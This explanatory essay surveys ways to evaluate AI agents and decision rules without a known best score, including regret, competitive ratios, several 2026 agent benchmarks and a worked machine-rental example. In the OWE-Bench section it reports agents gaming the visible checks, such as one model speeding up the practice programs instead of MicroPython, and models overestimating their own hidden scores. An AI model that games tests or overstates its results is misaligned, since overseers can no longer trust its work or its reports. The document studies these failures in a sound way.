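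These results don't establish how current models would perform against the 2024 adversary. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) still lists controlling regret when the environment changes abruptly or persistently as future work.

### Low regret against a constant ratio

Sublinear regret and a constant competitive ratio can be conflicting goals when an agent is penalized for changing actions. A competitive ratio is constant if it stays below a fixed number however long the run.

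Suppose that every morning one of two roads has a ten-minute delay, and moving the van from one road to the other also takes ten minutes. One agent never moves, and another moves after every delay. The table gives the average minutes lost per 100 mornings.

| Pattern of delays | Never moves | Moves after every delay | Best fixed road | Clairvoyant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes road every 100 mornings | 500 | 20 | 500 | 10 |
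| Changes road every morning | 500 | 2,000 | 500 | 500 |

The agent that never moves has no regret in either case. In the slow pattern, however, it loses 50 times as much as the clairvoyant, and this factor grows as the spells get longer. The agent that moves after every delay never loses more than about four times as much as the clairvoyant, but in the fast pattern its regret grows by 1,500 minutes every 100 mornings.

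Better agents can improve on these two, but none can avoid the conflict entirely. In *A Tale of Two Metrics* (2013), Lachlan Andrew and colleagues proved that for a broad class of problems with switching costs, no algorithm can guarantee both sublinear regret and a constant competitive ratio, even if it randomises and the losses are linear. They also found an algorithm that comes close to guaranteeing both when each decision is a single number, such as how many servers to run. Its regret is sublinear, and its competitive ratio can be made to grow as slowly as one likes.

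## How current agent benchmarks set a target without knowing the best score

Regret and the competitive ratio compare an agent with something the evaluator can calculate, such as the best fixed road or the route of someone who foresaw every jam. Nobody can calculate the equivalent for designing an aircraft or speeding up a database. Benchmark designers still want to measure how much of the possible improvement an agent achieved, so they choose a target as the reference score. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) does this for 26 engineering tasks, with targets from several kinds of source.

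### Percentages of an estimated ceiling

In each OWE-Bench task, an agent starts with a working but poor solution, some example cases and a time limit of 4 to 18 hours. A separate program then scores its final version on cases the agent never saw. Cole and colleagues convert that raw score r into a normalised one:

normalised score = (r − b) / (c − b)

Here b is the baseline, the score of the starting solution, and c is the ceiling, an estimate of what current technology can achieve. Normalised scores below 0 count as 0, and those above 1 count as 1. If the starting solution scores 20, the ceiling is 100 and the agent scores 60, the agent's normalised score is 0.5.

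| Source of the ceiling | Tasks | Example of a 100% score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | 6 | Every hidden chess puzzle solved |
| Engineering bound | 6 | 95% of the gap to a chip's estimated top speed closed |
| Best known result plus a margin | 4 | Concrete frames 0.37% cheaper than the best known designs |
| Model or reference solution | 8 | Gaps in satellite images filled as well as by a model trained on the hidden answers |
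| Authors' target | 2 | Full marks from an aircraft simulator that the authors calibrated by hand |

A score of 70% means something different in each row. In the chess task, the agent must train a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to solve the puzzles. Every puzzle has a right answer, but it may be impossible to train such a small model to find them all within the budget. The satellite ceiling resembles a clairvoyant optimum, because it comes from a model that had information no agent gets. The concrete ceiling may be too low, since the cheapest possible safe frame could cost much less than the best existing design. Cole and colleagues warn that agents may be unable to reach some ceilings and may exceed others.

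Benchmark designers also choose the scale between baseline and ceiling. For programs that run on graphics chips, the raw score is ln(1/(1 − p)) / ln 20, where p is the fraction of the way from the baseline to the estimated bound. Getting halfway earns 0.23, three quarters of the way 0.46, and 95% of the way 1. Each halving of the remaining gap adds the same amount to the score, which suits engineers who find the last improvements hardest. But an agent that gets halfway scores less than half of the 0.53 it would earn on a straight-line scale with the same ceiling.

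### How a wrong ceiling changes the winner

Suppose a benchmark has two tasks, both with a baseline of 0 and an estimated ceiling of 100. Agent X scores 60 on task 1 and 30 on task 2. Agent Y scores 40 on task 1 and 45 on task 2.

| Ceiling of task 1 | Agent X's average | Agent Y's average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | (60% + 30%) / 2 = 45% | (40% + 45%) / 2 = 42.5% |
| 200 | (30% + 30%) / 2 = 30% | (20% + 45%) / 2 = 32.5% |

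X leads if the estimated ceiling for task 1 is right, but Y leads if the true ceiling is 200. Y overtakes X once the true ceiling passes 133, so underestimating it by a quarter is enough to change the ranking. Raising a task's ceiling makes each raw point on that task count for less. Ceilings therefore act as weights, like the weights on environments in Legg-Hutter intelligence, and changing them can't put X behind Y if X is ahead on every task.

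Some of OWE-Bench's ceilings are uncertain by more than that. One task is to make the graphics library LVGL run with fewer instructions. The ceiling is a 6.64-fold reduction, but the cost model behind it gave a range from 3.7 to 8.3. If the score rose linearly from 0% for no reduction to 100% at the ceiling, a version that needed a third of the original instructions would score 35% with the chosen ceiling, 74% with the lowest and 27% with the highest.

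A ceiling that is too low also hides differences among the best results. Out of 112 attempts at the aircraft task, one design, by Claude Fable 5.2, reached the ceiling, and a better aircraft would have received the same score.

### What the leaderboard can support

Cole and colleagues ran fourteen models eight times on every task. The four best averages were:

| Model | Normalised score | Cost per attempt |
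|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 54.6% | $105 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44.2% | $235 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41.6% | $76 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 41.2% | $52 |

An error in one of the 26 ceilings has a limited effect on the overall scores. If a model leads another by 50 points on a task with a baseline of zero, doubling the ceiling halves that lead and changes the overall difference by about one point. That could reverse the order of Opus 5.5 and Sol, but it would barely change Fable 5.2's lead of 10.4 points. Errors in many ceilings could change it more. Fable 5.2 scored higher than Astra on 16 of the 26 tasks, a count that hardly depends on the ceilings. Two equally good models would split the tasks at least that unevenly about a third of the time. The evidence for a clear lead therefore comes from the size of the differences, which does depend on the ceilings. The published 95% interval for the lead,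 3.7 to 17.1 points, accounts for variation between tasks but not for errors in the ceilings.

Cole and colleagues rejected any task on which a frontier agent averaged two thirds of the way to the ceiling, so a score of 54.6% is weak evidence of how well an agent would do ordinary engineering work. They calibrated the difficulty with Astra, Sol, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, the predecessor of Fable 5.2. The filter is fairer among those four than if they had used only one, but it may still have put Fable 5.2's closest rivals at a disadvantage, because it removed tasks they were good at.

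### The time limit is part of the target

Fable 5.2 leads only when it has plenty of time. Cole and colleagues reran six of the models with shorter limits, down to 1/128 of the full time. Astra was 5 to 7 points ahead of Fable 5.2 with an eighth of the time or less, and the two were level with a quarter. The leader also changes when the budget is set in tokens or dollars. Astra does best with 50 million tokens, and Sol does best with $40. An evaluator comparing how well agents use limited resources has to say which resource is limited, and by how much.

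A time limit can affect an agent's score even if the agent never reaches it. When the researchers told Opus 5.5 that it had eight hours for the aircraft task instead of four, its score rose by 14.3 points, although 38 of the 48 runs with the eight-hour limit finished within four hours. With the four-hour limit, it had planned less work and often stopped after about an hour. We can tell that this was a poor use of the available time without knowing how good an aircraft could be.

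Comparing two ways of spending the same amount of time also doesn't require knowing the best possible score. On five tasks, Opus 5.5 and Sol either worked once for the full time or made two attempts at half the time each and submitted whichever did better on the example cases. Two short attempts didn't beat one long attempt on any of the tasks. Like the same-model oracle in R³-Bench, this comparison measures a model against something the same model can do.

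### Cases the agent saw and cases it didn't

An engineer who has tested a design on a few cases must judge whether it will work on others. For 21 of the tasks, Cole and colleagues scored the agents' final versions on both the provided example cases and the hidden ones. Scores were 18 points higher on the provided cases, on average.

Part of this drop came from the design of two tasks, which supply data from some machines or regions and then test the solution on different ones. Without these two tasks, the average drop is 12 points. In the chess task, where the provided and hidden puzzles are of the same kind, the scores were almost identical.

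Other drops came from solutions that fitted the provided cases too closely. When asked to speed up MicroPython, which runs Python programs, Sol made the practice programs faster instead. About one in seven attempts at the software tasks passed every check on the provided cases and then scored zero on the hidden ones. Gemini 4 Argon's score dropped 35 points, about twice the typical drop, and it would rise from eighth place to fifth if the benchmark graded agents on the provided cases.

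After each run, the model read the log and forecast its scores on the provided and hidden cases. All fourteen models overestimated their hidden scores, by an average of 21 points, and they expected their scores to drop by only 5.5 points from provided to hidden cases. They also gave ranges that they considered 80% likely to contain the hidden score, but only 55% of those ranges did. A different ceiling would change how many points the models were off by, but they would still have overestimated their scores.

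More testing made little difference. The researchers gave agents another hour to work on finished solutions to two tasks, and told some of them to keep a change only if it did better on the provided cases. Those agents left the solution unchanged more often than the others but scored no higher, because they were repeating the checks that had misled them.

Yet the provided cases were useful for choosing between versions. Picking whichever of eight attempts scored best on the provided cases raised the hidden score by 6.4 points over a random pick, about half the gain from a perfect pick. A ranking is enough to choose between two designs, but an agent deciding whether a bridge is safe to open needs to know how well the design will perform, and these agents' forecasts were much worse at that.

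### Experts as the target

A benchmark designer who can't estimate a ceiling can use an expert's result instead. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OPT-BENCH*, did this for 20 machine-learning tasks and 10 NP-hard problems, including the travelling salesman. Their score has the same form as OWE-Bench's, with the expert's result in place of the ceiling:

(agent's result − initial result) / (expert's result − initial result)

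For machine learning, the expert results are gold-medal entries from Kaggle, a site that runs public competitions. For the NP-hard problems, the "human expert" is a program, such as simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a solution and accepts some that make it worse early on to avoid getting stuck. The models, from 2024 and 2025, closed up to 65% of the gap on the machine-learning tasks, and the best reached about 79% on the NP-hard ones.

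These percentages depend on how well the expert did. Suppose the initial tour is 1,000 km long, the expert's is 800 km and the agent's is 842 km. The agent scores 158/200, or 79%. If the expert's tour had been 900 km, the same agent would have scored 158%. Neither percentage measures how far the agent's tour is from the shortest possible one. An evaluator could bound the optimum for problems like this by running a strong solver, but Li and colleagues deliberately avoided this because they wanted a stand-in for human reasoning.

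### Profit in a simulated business

A benchmark that scores agents in money can rank them without knowing the best possible score, because more money is always better. In *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), an agent starts with ¥100,000 and runs up to four online shops for a simulated year. It sets prices, ships orders and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom are fraudulent. The score is what the business owns at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest of 18 models, averaging about ¥1.43 million over five runs.

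Nobody knows what the best strategy would have earned, so ¥1.43 million might be most of the possible profit or a small part of it. Total profit also combines the results of many decisions. The model that earned it came 16th at avoiding fraud, but its total profit doesn't show whether this was a weakness concealed by good sales or whether losing some money to fraud was worth it to trade with more suppliers. An average over five runs can also hide risk, and four of the 18 models went bankrupt in some of their runs.

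Fan, Shen and colleagues therefore measured six other aspects of the agents' behaviour, including whether they learned to bargain. Over 8,647 repeat purchases of the same item from the same honest supplier, 16 of the 18 models showed no clear sign of getting lower prices as the year went on. This points to a likely missed opportunity without requiring anyone to calculate the highest possible profit. However, when the researchers plot all the measures together, they set the best of the 18 models to 1 and the worst to 0. A new model that beat the current best would therefore lower the others' scores, even though their shops' results had not changed.

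### Human time

The evaluation organisation METR measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that these capabilities are improving rapidly in public models and becoming harder to measure.

Suppose a model completes 80% of the tasks that take people one hour, half of those that take eight and 20% of those that take 64. Its horizon is eight hours, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Calculating this requires a test of success and a record of people's times, but no estimate of the best possible result. If the eight-hour figure was a guess and people would really have needed four, the same runs give a horizon of four hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated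 AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the times for long tasks were more often guessed than measured. METR's suite also had few tasks hard enough for the newest models. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. METR's update of November 2026 added much longer tasks.

Time horizons don't measure quality beyond the pass mark or the cost of the model's own work. They are also best suited to tasks where a program can check the answer. METR tried some tasks that need judgment, and its staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

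### An employer's standard

Epoch AI, a research group, graded models on tasks from its own work by asking whether it would accept the result from an employee. In the first round, it gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In the November round, which Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none of six models met the employee standard, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

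This target can cover work that no program can check, and an employer has good reason to care about it. But it reflects the needs and tastes of one small organisation, and another employer might weigh the same faults differently. Work that fails the standard can also still be useful. A draft that needs an hour of correction may be worth having if a person would have taken two days to write it.

### Looking for contradictions

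One kind of test needs no target. Suppose the delivery agent puts the chance of a jam tomorrow at 20%, and the chance of a jam in fog at 30%. Every jam in fog is a jam, so the estimates can't both be right, and their errors must add up to at least 10 percentage points. The evaluator can therefore put a lower limit on the agent's error without knowing the true probabilities, much as one can bound the length of the shortest tour without finding it.

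This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy. A similar test checks for framing effects, in which the description of a choice changes the decision. In one version, the agent is told that the ring road takes 20 minutes on four mornings in five and 60 on the fifth, while the town streets take 32. In the other, it is told that the ring road saves 12 minutes on four mornings in five and loses 28 on the fifth, compared with the town streets. The choice is the same in both versions, so an agent that picks a different road each time has picked the worse one once, unless the roads are equally good. Other tests check for circular preferences.

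*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests for the conjunction fallacy and framing effects as part of a large collection of tests from psychology, economics and game theory. GPT-4o and the other stronger models of that generation were less prone than people to most of the decision biases tested. However, these puzzles are well known, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have reproduced answers from their training data.

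Most of the collection tests something other than consistency. Some scores come from questionnaires, such as one on how much the respondent enjoys thinking, and others from puzzles with known answers. In the games, copies of a model play each other, and a model counts as more rational the closer it comes to a Nash equilibrium. This scoring can reward a losing move. In the usual version of the beauty contest, one of these games, players choose numbers from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. The equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0, but if the other players average 30, the best choice is about 20 and a player who chooses 0 is likely to lose.

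A more recent measure also needs a reference. Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, define a model's rational value risk as

E[U(rational answer)] − E[U(model's answer)]

where U scores an answer from 0 to 1. In mathematics, a rational answer is simply a correct one and scores 1. In conversation nobody knows the best reply, so they use the replies of a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and a judge model compares both sets of replies with ones that people preferred. For Qwen2.5-7B on one set of conversations, the risk was 0.034 when the model judged the replies itself and 0.208 when another model did. The sixfold difference comes from the judge, since the model being tested was the same. A model that gave better replies than DeepSeek-V4-Pro would come out as more than perfectly rational.

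### Consistent and wrong

Qian and He found that models did better when they sampled several answers to a question and kept the most common one. This works only if the model is usually right. Suppose it answers yes-or-no questions independently each time. If it is right 60% of the time, the majority of five answers is right 68% of the time, but if it is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 32% of the time. Taking the majority makes the final answers vary less in both cases, but it makes them less accurate in the second.

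Consistency tests have the same weakness. An agent that always picks whichever road comes first in the alphabet is consistent, because its preferences don't form a cycle and rewording the trip times doesn't change its choice. An agent's beliefs can also be coherent but false. If it is sure that nine mornings in ten have a jam, it will take the town streets every day and average 32 minutes instead of 28, and comparing its answers with one another won't reveal the mistake.

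A contradiction also doesn't show how much an agent loses. Take-the-best with randomly ordered cues was inconsistent but lost little accuracy. An evaluator who finds a contradiction still has to check the agent's results to see whether it matters. The evaluator also has to compare forecasts with the traffic to catch the agent that expects jams nine days in ten.

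## One purchase decision scored by all three standards

An evaluator who checks an agent's results still has to choose a standard, and that choice can determine which agent wins. An example that can be worked out by hand shows when this happens. An agent takes on a series of jobs that each need a machine, which it can rent for $1 a day or buy for $10. A purchased machine is worthless once the job ends. Eighty percent of the jobs last 3 days, and the other 20% last 30. This is the ski-rental problem, except that we know how often each length occurs.

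Three agents handle these jobs differently.

- The **late buyer** rents for nine days and buys on day 10 if the job is still running.
- The **early buyer** rents for three days and buys on day 4 if the job is still running.
- The **forecaster** spends $1 of computation on a forecast of the job's length, which is always right in this environment. It then buys at once if the job will be long and only rents if it will be short.

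### The scores

| Agent | 3-day job | 30-day job | Average cost | Worst ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late buyer | $3 | 9 + 10 = $19 | 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 19 = $6.20 | 19/10 = 1.9 |
| Early buyer | $3 | 3 + 10 = $13 | 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 13 = $5.00 | 13/4 = 3.25 |
| Forecaster | 1 + 3 = $4 | 1 + 10 = $11 | 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 11 = $5.40 | no limit |

The worst ratio covers every possible job length, including lengths that never occur here. The early buyer does worst on a job that ends on day 4, when it pays $13 and a clairvoyant would pay $4. If forecasts can be wrong, the forecaster's ratio has no upper limit, like that of the skier who trusts a forecast completely. Kumar and colleagues proved that such an agent pays at most $1 more than the clairvoyant for each day of forecast error, not counting the fee. But a job can overrun its forecast by any number of days, so this doesn't limit the ratio. Even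 if forecasts were always right, the forecaster would pay $2 for a one-day job that would cost the clairvoyant $1, and its ratio of 2 would still be worse than the late buyer's.

By resource rationality, the early buyer is the best of the three. An agent that knew each job's length for free would average 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 10 = $4.40, which is $0.60 less than the early buyer's $5.00. The forecast costs $1, so its value of computation is −$0.40. The early buyer is also best by ecological rationality, because it has the lowest average cost in this environment. The late buyer is best by competitive ratio, although it costs $1.20 more per job on average than the early buyer.

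The early buyer's average cost is $0.60 above the clairvoyant's, but no agent without a forecast could have done better. Buying before day 4 costs at least $10 on every job, each day of delay after day 4 adds $0.20 to the average, and never buying averages $8.40. In *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality*, Cui and Dinitz (2026) use the best policy for the true probabilities as their reference score because, they argue, a comparison with hindsight mixes the loss from a bad forecast with unavoidable loss. In a version of their example, half the jobs last 5 days and half last 20. The best policy averages $10 and the clairvoyant $7.50, so even an agent that knew the probabilities exactly would appear to waste $2.50 per job.

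### Changing one thing at a time

Each row of this table changes one feature of the example and gives the new average costs.

| Change | Late buyer | Early buyer | Forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $6.20 | **$5.00** | $5.40 |
| Forecast costs $0.50 | $6.20 | $5.00 | **$4.90** |
| One forecast in ten is wrong | $6.20 | **$5.00** | $6.36 |
| Half of the jobs are long | $11.00 | $8.00 | **$7.50** |
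| Short jobs last 5 days | $7.80 | $13.00 | **$7.00** |

The two buyers' worst ratios are 1.9 and 3.25 in every row, because these ratios depend only on the price and the day of purchase.

The forecaster has the lowest average whenever the forecast costs less than the $0.60 it saves. It would also have the lowest average at the original price of $1 if more than a third of the jobs were long, because the forecast would then save more than $1.

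The forecaster pays $11 for a short job that it expects to be long, and $31 for a long job that it expects to be short. If more than about 8% of its forecasts are wrong, it has the highest average cost of the three. It can reduce this risk by buying on day 10 if a job that it expected to be short is still running. This adds no cost when forecasts are right, because short jobs end on day 3. When one forecast in ten is wrong, it lowers the average cost from $6.36 to $6.14. It also limits the forecaster's worst ratio to 11, which occurs when a one-day job was expected to be long. The forecaster's original lack of a guarantee revealed its vulnerability to wrong forecasts, which its average cost of $5.40 did not show.

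*Online Algorithms with Uncertainty-Quantified Predictions* (2023) offers a measure between the average and the worst case for forecasts with a stated chance of being wrong. The measure adds the ratio for a correct forecast to the worst ratio for an incorrect one, each weighted by its probability. If a forecast of a short job has a 10% chance of being wrong, buying on day 10 scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1.9 = 1.09, leaving out the fee. Renting throughout has no finite score if the forecast has any chance of being wrong.

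The last row of the table shows how much the early buyer's rule depends on its environment. When short jobs last 5 days, it buys a machine on day 4 of every job and pays $13 per job. A rule that bought on day 6 would average 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 15 = $7.00, the same as the forecaster. The forecaster has the best result in that row to itself only because the table doesn't include the day-6 rule.

### When resource and ecological rationality agree

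Once the environment, the available procedures and the penalty for the resources each one uses are fixed, the same procedure must come first under resource and ecological rationality, because both rank procedures by their average result minus that penalty.

An ecological test and a test of resource rationality can rank the agents differently if only one of them includes the computation fee. An ecological test that scored only the purchase decisions would put the forecaster first, at $4.40, while a test of resource rationality that included the fee would put the early buyer first. The evaluators could resolve the difference by deciding whether the fee counts.

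Ortmann and Spiliopoulos defend the claim that a well-adapted simple rule can save effort and still make better decisions. The example illustrates this when one forecast in ten is wrong. Even without its fee, the forecaster then pays $5.36 on average, which is more than the early buyer pays with less computation. The early buyer also does better under resource rationality, because computation that makes decisions worse isn't worth a fee.

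The competitive ratio can rank the buyers differently from the other two standards because it doesn't account for how often each job length occurs and normally covers lengths that never occur. If we restrict it to jobs of 3 and 30 days, the early buyer's ratio falls to 13/10 = 1.3. The forecaster's is 4/3, or about 1.33, if its forecasts are right, and the late buyer's is still 1.9. All three standards then rank the early buyer first. But knowing which lengths are possible isn't enough to guarantee that the standards agree. If half of the jobs are long, the forecaster has the lowest average, while the early buyer still has the lowest restricted ratio.

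### Are the standards rivals?

Gigerenzer's *The rationality wars* (2024) describes a long conflict among competing readings of Simon's bounded rationality. It argues that maximising expected utility can't deal with uncertainty, as when a firm launches a new product, or with intractable problems such as chess. *Beyond qualified ignorance* likewise argues that if most uncertainty in the natural world can't be quantified, this mainly undermines the idea of optimality.

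The argument that all three standards are rivals has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A standard of rationality identifies the procedure that an agent ought to use.
2. The standards can identify different procedures for the same agent in the same situation.
3. The agent can use only one of those procedures.
4. Therefore, at most one of the standards can be correct.

The third premise is true here, since an agent can't both buy on day 4 and wait until day 10. The second premise is doubtful because the case for day 4 relies on knowing how often each job length occurs, while the case for day 10 assumes no such knowledge, and an agent with that information is in a different situation from one without it. For resource and ecological rationality, the second premise is false once the environment, procedures and costs are fixed.

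One can also reject the first premise. Fuel consumption and crash ratings may favour different cars, but that doesn't make either measurement wrong. Similarly, the three standards may measure different things. Resource rationality measures how close an agent comes to the best its machine can do. Ecological rationality measures how well a rule works in a particular environment, usually compared with other rules. The competitive ratio measures how much more an agent might pay than a clairvoyant, if any future is possible.

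Published comparisons mostly support this reply, although some concern a slightly different pair of views. Rich (2018), in *Comparing the axiomatic and ecological approaches to rationality*, compares ecological rationality with the traditional approach, which tests whether choices are consistent. Rich observes that the two seem opposed but address different questions in different formal languages, and provides a common framework for comparing them. *Axiomatic and ecological rationality* concludes that each approach can incorporate important insights from the other.

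In *Rethinking Rationality*, Pothos and Pleskac (2022) consider resource rationality, ecological rationality and two other approaches. They doubt that one is right and the rest wrong, and expect an eventual theory to combine parts of each. The blog post *Inquiry under bounds* already combines several of these ideas. It holds that rationality concerns the process of inquiry and often requires simple heuristics, and that how well a process works depends on the environment.

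The reply that the standards answer different questions seems right for an evaluator, who can measure both an agent's average cost and its worst ratio without contradiction. But people can still disagree about whether anyone knows the probabilities well enough to rely on them, and about what the agent should do. An agent that half trusts its probabilities still has to pick a day to buy, and the reply doesn't help it choose one.

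### Limiting the worst case first

Such an agent can set the highest ratio it will risk, then choose the rule with the lowest average cost within that limit.

| Highest acceptable ratio | Best day to buy | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3.25 | 4 | $5.00 |
| 2.8 | 5 | $5.20 |
| 2.5 | 6 | $5.40 |
| 2 | 9 | $6.00 |
| 1.9 | 10 | $6.20 |

Waiting one more day, until day 5, lowers the worst ratio from 3.25 to 2.8 and adds only $0.20 to the average. The day-5 rule is also better than the forecaster by both measures.

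Kim and Fan's experiments compared rules in this order. With a purchase price of 50 and a worst-case limit of 1.7, their randomised rule consistently did better under the forecast probabilities than rules based on the work of Kumar and colleagues. Even with a limit set, the agent may still have to choose when to buy. In *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025), the agent may buy at any moment, and a limit of 3 with a price of $10 allows any time from 5 to 20 days. The paper defines three best times within such a range, depending on whether the agent cares about the worst result, the average, or the average of the worst few.

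Cui and Dinitz's method instead hedges against wrong probabilities. It finds the best day to buy according to the forecast, then delays the purchase by the square root of the price. With a price of $10, the delay is about three days, so the agent buys on day 7 instead of day 4. Its average cost rises from $5.00 to $5.60, and its worst ratio falls to 16/7, or about 2.3. If short jobs actually last 5 days, it averages $7.20, only $0.20 more than the best fixed rule for those jobs, while buying on day 4 would average $13.

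They also proved a guarantee for a version of this method that buys earlier when the forecast gives little chance of a long job. They measure the forecast's error as the average distance, in days, that its probabilities must move to match the true ones. For example, moving 80% of the probability from 3 days to 5 gives an error of 1.6 days. For a purchase price b, the extra cost compared with the best policy is at most a constant times √b, multiplied by the error if the error is more than one day. However wrong the forecast is, the extra cost never exceeds a constant times b log b. No method can improve on the b log b limit by more than a constant factor without giving up the √b guarantee for accurate forecasts.

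Someone still has to decide how much to trust the forecast. *Learning Predictions for Algorithms with Predictions* (2022) calls this choice crucial and notes that earlier work left it to the user. It proposes learning the right level of trust from a series of past cases, which works only if the agent has seen enough similar ones.

### What an evaluator needs to know

| Standard | What the evaluator needs | What the evaluator can do without |
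|---|---|---|
| Resource rationality | The probabilities of different situations, the procedures the machine can run, and the cost of each | The clairvoyant's result |
| Ecological rationality | A defined population of situations, a fair sample from it, and rival rules to run on that sample | The best possible procedure |
| Competitive ratio | Which futures are possible, what a clairvoyant would pay in each, and a proof that covers them all | The probabilities |

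For the rental jobs, we know everything in the middle column. A firm with records of 500 past jobs could run an ecological test by replaying those jobs with each agent. It could also estimate the probabilities from the records, but to test for resource rationality it would need to know what other procedures its machine could run. A firm entering a new business would have no records, but it could still calculate the competitive ratios of the two buyers because their rules are simple enough to analyse.

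Pothos and Pleskac argue that researchers need a theory of the environment before they can say where each approach to rationality applies. For a benchmark, that theory may only need to explain why the test jobs should resemble later ones. If short jobs last 3 days because of a contract that is about to expire, even a perfect sample of last year's jobs is a poor guide to next year's costs.

### Choosing a standard after seeing the results

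A designer who can pick the standard after the test can make any of the three agents win. The late buyer has the best worst-case guarantee, and the early buyer has the lowest average cost. The forecaster makes the same purchase decision as a clairvoyant on every job, so it wins if the designer leaves out the fee.

A designer can also exploit the choices that a single standard leaves open. Removing the early buyer from the available procedures makes the forecaster the resource-rational choice, at $5.40 against $6.20. Pothos and Pleskac consider a similar worry, that low enough limits could make any decision seem rational. They answer that one can still say which of two decisions is more rational. That helps here only if the comparison still includes the better alternative.

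Reporting all three standards makes it harder to hide an unfavourable result. A reader who sees both the early buyer's average cost of $5.00 and its ratio of 3.25 knows that it is cheap on average but can do badly on an unexpected job. But a designer can still manipulate all three results. If the designer leaves out the forecast's fee, assumes that forecasts are always right and allows only jobs of 3 and 30 days, the forecaster has the lowest average cost, $4.40, and the best possible ratio, 1. It then ranks first by every standard without changing any of its decisions.

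Counting how many standards an agent wins is also misleading. In the original example, the early buyer wins two out of three, but resource and ecological rationality both use the same average cost, so the count includes it twice. Combining the scores into an index would require weights, which a designer could also choose after the test.

It is more useful to choose the job mix, the fee, the list of rivals and the main standard before the test, based on the agent's intended use. A firm with thousands of small jobs can absorb an occasional bad one and should care mostly about the average. A firm that could be bankrupted by a single large bill should first limit the size of that bill. The limit should probably be in dollars rather than a ratio, since paying $13 instead of $4 more than triples the bill but is unlikely to ruin anyone.

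The evaluator should also publish the length and cost of every job, including computation. A reader whose short jobs last 5 days could see what each agent paid for jobs of that length and recalculate the averages for a different mix of jobs. If the test included no 5-day jobs, the reader would know that the published average doesn't cover them.
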